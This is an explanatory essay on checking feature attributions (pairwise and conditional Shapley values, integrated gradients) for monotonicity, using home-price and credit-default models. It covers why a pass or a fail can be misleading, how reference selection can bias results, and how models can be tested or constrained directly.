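A monotonicity score depends on the model, the attribution method, the references and the measure. If floor area gets a negative attribution where we expected a positive one, the model may never have learned that size adds value, or the method may have distorted what the model learned. The reference may also have produced mixtures unlike any real home, or the measure may have counted a harmless zero as a miss. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem when evaluating attributions for neural networks. They turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, or either of these from the side effects of altering the data.

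The expectation can also be wrong. Suppose the recorded floor area of each home includes the garage, buyers pay only for living space, and garage size is unrelated to the amount of living space. A good model subtracts the garage from the recorded area, so a larger garage gets a negative attribution, even though garage size and price are uncorrelated in the data. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Shapley values and integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressors, and treats this as a defect. But the negative attribution is correct for someone who wants to know what the model does with garage area.

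### Where the blame for a failure can lie

The axioms narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Suppose we raise only the explicand's floor area, keep the reference fixed and calculate the attributions exactly. If the pairwise Shapley value for floor area falls, the model's predicted price must fall with floor area at one or more of the crossed inputs, because the value is a weighted average of changes in the prediction. We can find where this happens by checking every mixture of the other features. If the two homes differ in ten features, there are only 512 mixtures of the other nine. The mixture we find may be a home that nobody would build, in which case the fault is real but may never affect a prediction that matters. If we estimate the value from sampled subsets instead, sampling error could also cause a small fall.

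A fall in a conditional Shapley value proves much less, because correlated features can cause a fall even in a sound model, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's linear example. They also show that conditional values equal marginal values when the features are independent. A fall would then point to a fault in the model again, but the features of homes are far from independent.

For integrated gradients, a fall in the attribution may only mean that the line from reference to explicand has moved, as in the resistor example. The sign is more informative. The attribution is the feature difference multiplied by an average slope along the line, so a wrong sign means the slope is negative somewhere on it.

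| Attribution | It falls when only the feature rises | It has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Shapley | The model falls at some crossed input | The model falls at some crossed input |
| Conditional Shapley | The model or correlated features | The model or correlated features |
| Integrated gradients | The model or the moving line | The model falls somewhere on the line |

With any of these methods, a low rank correlation across many pairs does not show that the model is faulty. The toy model of home prices scored −1 on three of its pairs even though nothing was wrong.

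### A faulty network that passed

The opposite error is to miss a fault that the model has. Chen trained a small neural network to predict from nine features whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment. The network ranked a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter about 80 per cent of the time. Chen then explained the prediction for a borrower with three payments at least 90 days late, one 60 to 89 days late and one 30 to 59 days late. Every feature of the reference was zero.

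When Chen added a second payment 30 to 59 days late and changed nothing else, the network's predicted probability of default fell by 0.015. This is a fault, because another late payment should not lower the predicted risk. The pairwise Shapley value for these payments still rose, as it would for a model without this fault. The integrated-gradients value fell, but it can also fall for a model without the fault, so Chen could not conclude anything from it. Both values stayed positive, so checking their signs would also have missed the fault.

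The pairwise value could rise because it depends mostly on hypothetical borrowers. This borrower differs from the reference in eight features, so the attribution averages the effect of the late payments over 128 mixtures of the borrower's and the reference's values for the other seven. The mixture with all the borrower's own values has a weight of one eighth, so the fall of 0.015 there lowers the attribution by only about 0.002. An average rise of just over 0.002 across the other mixtures is enough to outweigh that.

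A closer reference would have exposed the fault. If we compare the borrower's new record with the old one, only one feature differs, and its attribution is −0.015, so the check correctly fails. A monotonicity score that drops as the references get closer can therefore mean that the explanations have become better at revealing a bad model.

A pass does not certify the model, because the proof of demand monotonicity runs in one direction only, from a model that never falls to an attribution that never falls. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a two-feature model that makes the point with very little arithmetic. With its parameter set to 1, the model returns −5 at (0, 0), 3 at (0, 1), and 1 whenever the first feature is 1. All four inputs are equally likely. If the second feature is 1, raising the first from 0 to 1 lowers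 the output from 3 to 1, yet the first feature's Shapley value is zero both before and after. It has not fallen, so this counts as a pass. (Their own complaint is a different one. At (1, 1) the first feature settles the output by itself and gets zero, while the second, which can no longer change anything, gets 1.)

Which method catches a fault also depends on which rule the model has broken. In Chen's first explanation, integrated gradients gave less credit per payment to the 90-day delays than to the 60-day delay. That cannot happen in a model where a longer delay always adds at least as much risk as a shorter one, so the network had broken this rule too. The pairwise Shapley values showed a similar pattern, but they can do so even for a model that follows the rule, so here they did not prove a fault.

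### One score for the model and the explanation

Xu and colleagues use the sign-match rate to compare attribution methods, and the pairwise methods score highest. They also take the high rate as a sign that the model has learned sensible relationships. Each conclusion depends on the other. A low rate counts against a method only if we already know that the model has learned the effect, and a high rate counts in the model's favour only if we already trust the method to reveal the model's faults. Xu and colleagues do state the first condition when they discuss similarity, where they say that closer references can give more intuitive explanations, assuming that the model has learned the expected relationship.

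Comparing several methods on the same model helps, since differences between their scores can't come from the model alone, but it still doesn't show which method is better. Suppose the model wrongly lowers its predicted price for extra floor area in 20 per cent of pairs. A method that reported the direction correctly every time would score 80 per cent, while one that gave every larger home a positive attribution without using the model would score 100 per cent.

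People do judge models this way. Kumar and colleagues cite fieldwork in a corporate data-science team, where project managers decided that a model was useful because its highest-weighted features matched their business intuition. In another study they cite, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP calculates but used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy.

### Testing the model directly

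To avoid circular reasoning, we need to find out how the model behaves without using attributions. The simplest method is to change one feature of a real record slightly, keep the others fixed and compare the two predictions, as Xu and colleagues did for floor area in steps of 50 square feet. With 500 homes and one step each, this takes 1,000 predictions and gives the share of homes whose predicted price rises, falls or stays the same. The steps should be small, because adding 2,000 square feet to a cottage creates another off-manifold input.

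These results are a fairer standard for judging the attributions than our expectations are. If the model's predicted price falls from the smaller size to the larger and floor area gets a negative attribution, the explanation is right, although the sign-match rate counts it as a miss. If the price falls and the attribution is positive, the explanation hides a fault in the model, as it did with Chen's network. If the price rises and the attribution is negative, the likely cause is the mixtures, or correlated features if the method is conditional.

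Checking only real records can miss violations that lie between or beyond them. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, search more systematically. They approximate the black-box model with a second model that can be inspected, then use software-verification tools on the second model to calculate inputs that are likely to expose a violation, and test the original on those inputs. On 90 black-box models, this approach could find violations more effectively and efficiently than random and property-based testing. One pair of inputs that violates monotonicity proves that the model isn't monotone, but a search that finds no such pair may have missed one.

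The other option is to build a model that cannot break the rule. A neural network whose units' outputs rise with their inputs will follow the rule if every weight between the feature and the output is zero or above. Decision-tree software can reject any split on floor area that predicts a lower price for the larger homes, and keep later splits from reversing that order. Chen's second credit model adds the outputs of separate small networks, one for the three counts of late payments together and one for each remaining feature, and enforces the rules on the late payments. It was about as accurate as the unconstrained network.

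In this second model, Chen found a violation that only the attribution method could have caused. For a borrower with two payments at least 90 days late and one 60 to 89 days late, pairwise Shapley values gave less credit per payment to the longer delays, while integrated gradients ordered them correctly. With the unconstrained network, such a violation could have come from either the model or the method.

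A monotone model is less useful for studying similarity. The signs of its pairwise Shapley values are provably correct, so using closer references can change only the order of the attributions and the number of zeros. Results from a constrained model are also weak evidence about the faults of the unconstrained model that a company uses.

### References chosen for their explanations

People who can choose the reference can fool themselves more easily. If a home has ten candidate references and floor area gets the expected sign against only three of them, a program that keeps the most intuitive explanation will always show one of those three, so the reader will never learn about the other seven. In the earlier example of three homes identical except for size, choosing the smallest as the reference would have hidden the model's dip.

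Xu and colleagues avoid the crudest form of this because they select references by similarity, not by the resulting attributions. But if a developer adopts the most similar references *because* monotonicity scores rose with similarity, the developer has used the score to choose the rule, and the same objection applies. Xu and colleagues also describe a protocol for revising a model in response to its attributions and to knowledge of the housing market. A team that adjusts both the model and the references until the explanations look sensible can't tell from the final score which adjustment made them look that way.

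A selection rule should be justified by something other than the score. One could fix the rule in advance, or choose it by how realistic the mixtures are, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues measured with classifiers. The write-up should also report the rejected rules and their scores. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between attribution methods to choices that users never see, including the choice of reference.

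### What attributions can reveal about direction

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that attributions can be no better than guessing for learning how a model behaves near the explicand. Their theorem covers methods that are *complete* (the attributions add up to the difference in prediction) and *linear* (the attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of each model's attributions). Shapley values with a fixed reference and integrated gradients have both properties.

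The theorem has two conditions. The references must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough, as it easily is for neural networks. One consequence is that a user cannot reliably tell from the attributions whether raising a feature would raise the output. Two models of home prices that use only floor area show why (prices in thousands of dollars):

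| Floor area (square feet) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 (the reference) | 400 | 400 |
| 1,950 | 472 | 488 |
| 2,000 (the explicand) | 480 | 480 |
| 2,050 | 488 | 472 |

Floor area gets an attribution of +$80,000 in both models. An owner might want to know whether another 50 square feet would raise the predicted price. It would in model A but not in model B. Because the two explanations are the same, any rule for reading them must give the same answer for both models, so it will be wrong for one of them.

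The same problem can occur with ordinary curved models. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. A person with $x = 1$ has an above-average $x$ and an attribution of +2, so they might well conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output. But the output is already at its peak, so any increase in $x$ would lower it.

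Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying the model directly. Direct queries can outperform much more complicated attribution methods.

Some researchers have responded with methods that the theorem doesn't cover. *Prospector Heads* (2024) scores the pieces of an input, such as the words of a text, and deliberately does not require the scores to add up to the prediction. This doesn't show that the scores reveal which way a model's prediction would move if the input changed. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) address a related criticism, that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a decisive one. They attribute the problem to the value function rather than Shapley's formula, and propose replacements based on which features, once fixed, keep the prediction the same. This may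 well improve the ranking, but it helps little with monotonicity, because knowing that a feature keeps the prediction the same when fixed doesn't tell us which way the prediction would move if the feature changed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, and that ranking a collinear pair reduces to a coin flip. This result does not apply directly to the monotonicity check, which compares a single feature's attributions across instances and does not rank different features.

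The conditions of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem matter more here. If the model can never lower the price as floor area rises, model B is ruled out, but then we know the direction before calculating any attribution. The theorem also no longer applies if the reference lies inside the neighbourhood. With a home of 1,950 square feet as the reference, floor area gets +8,000 dollars in model A and −8,000 in model B, so the attributions distinguish the two models. This is a better argument for close references than that their explanations are intuitive. But when many features differ, the attribution is still an average and can hide a local fall, as it did for Chen's borrower. When only floor area differs, nothing is averaged, and the attribution is the difference between two predictions that anyone with access to the model could have compared directly.
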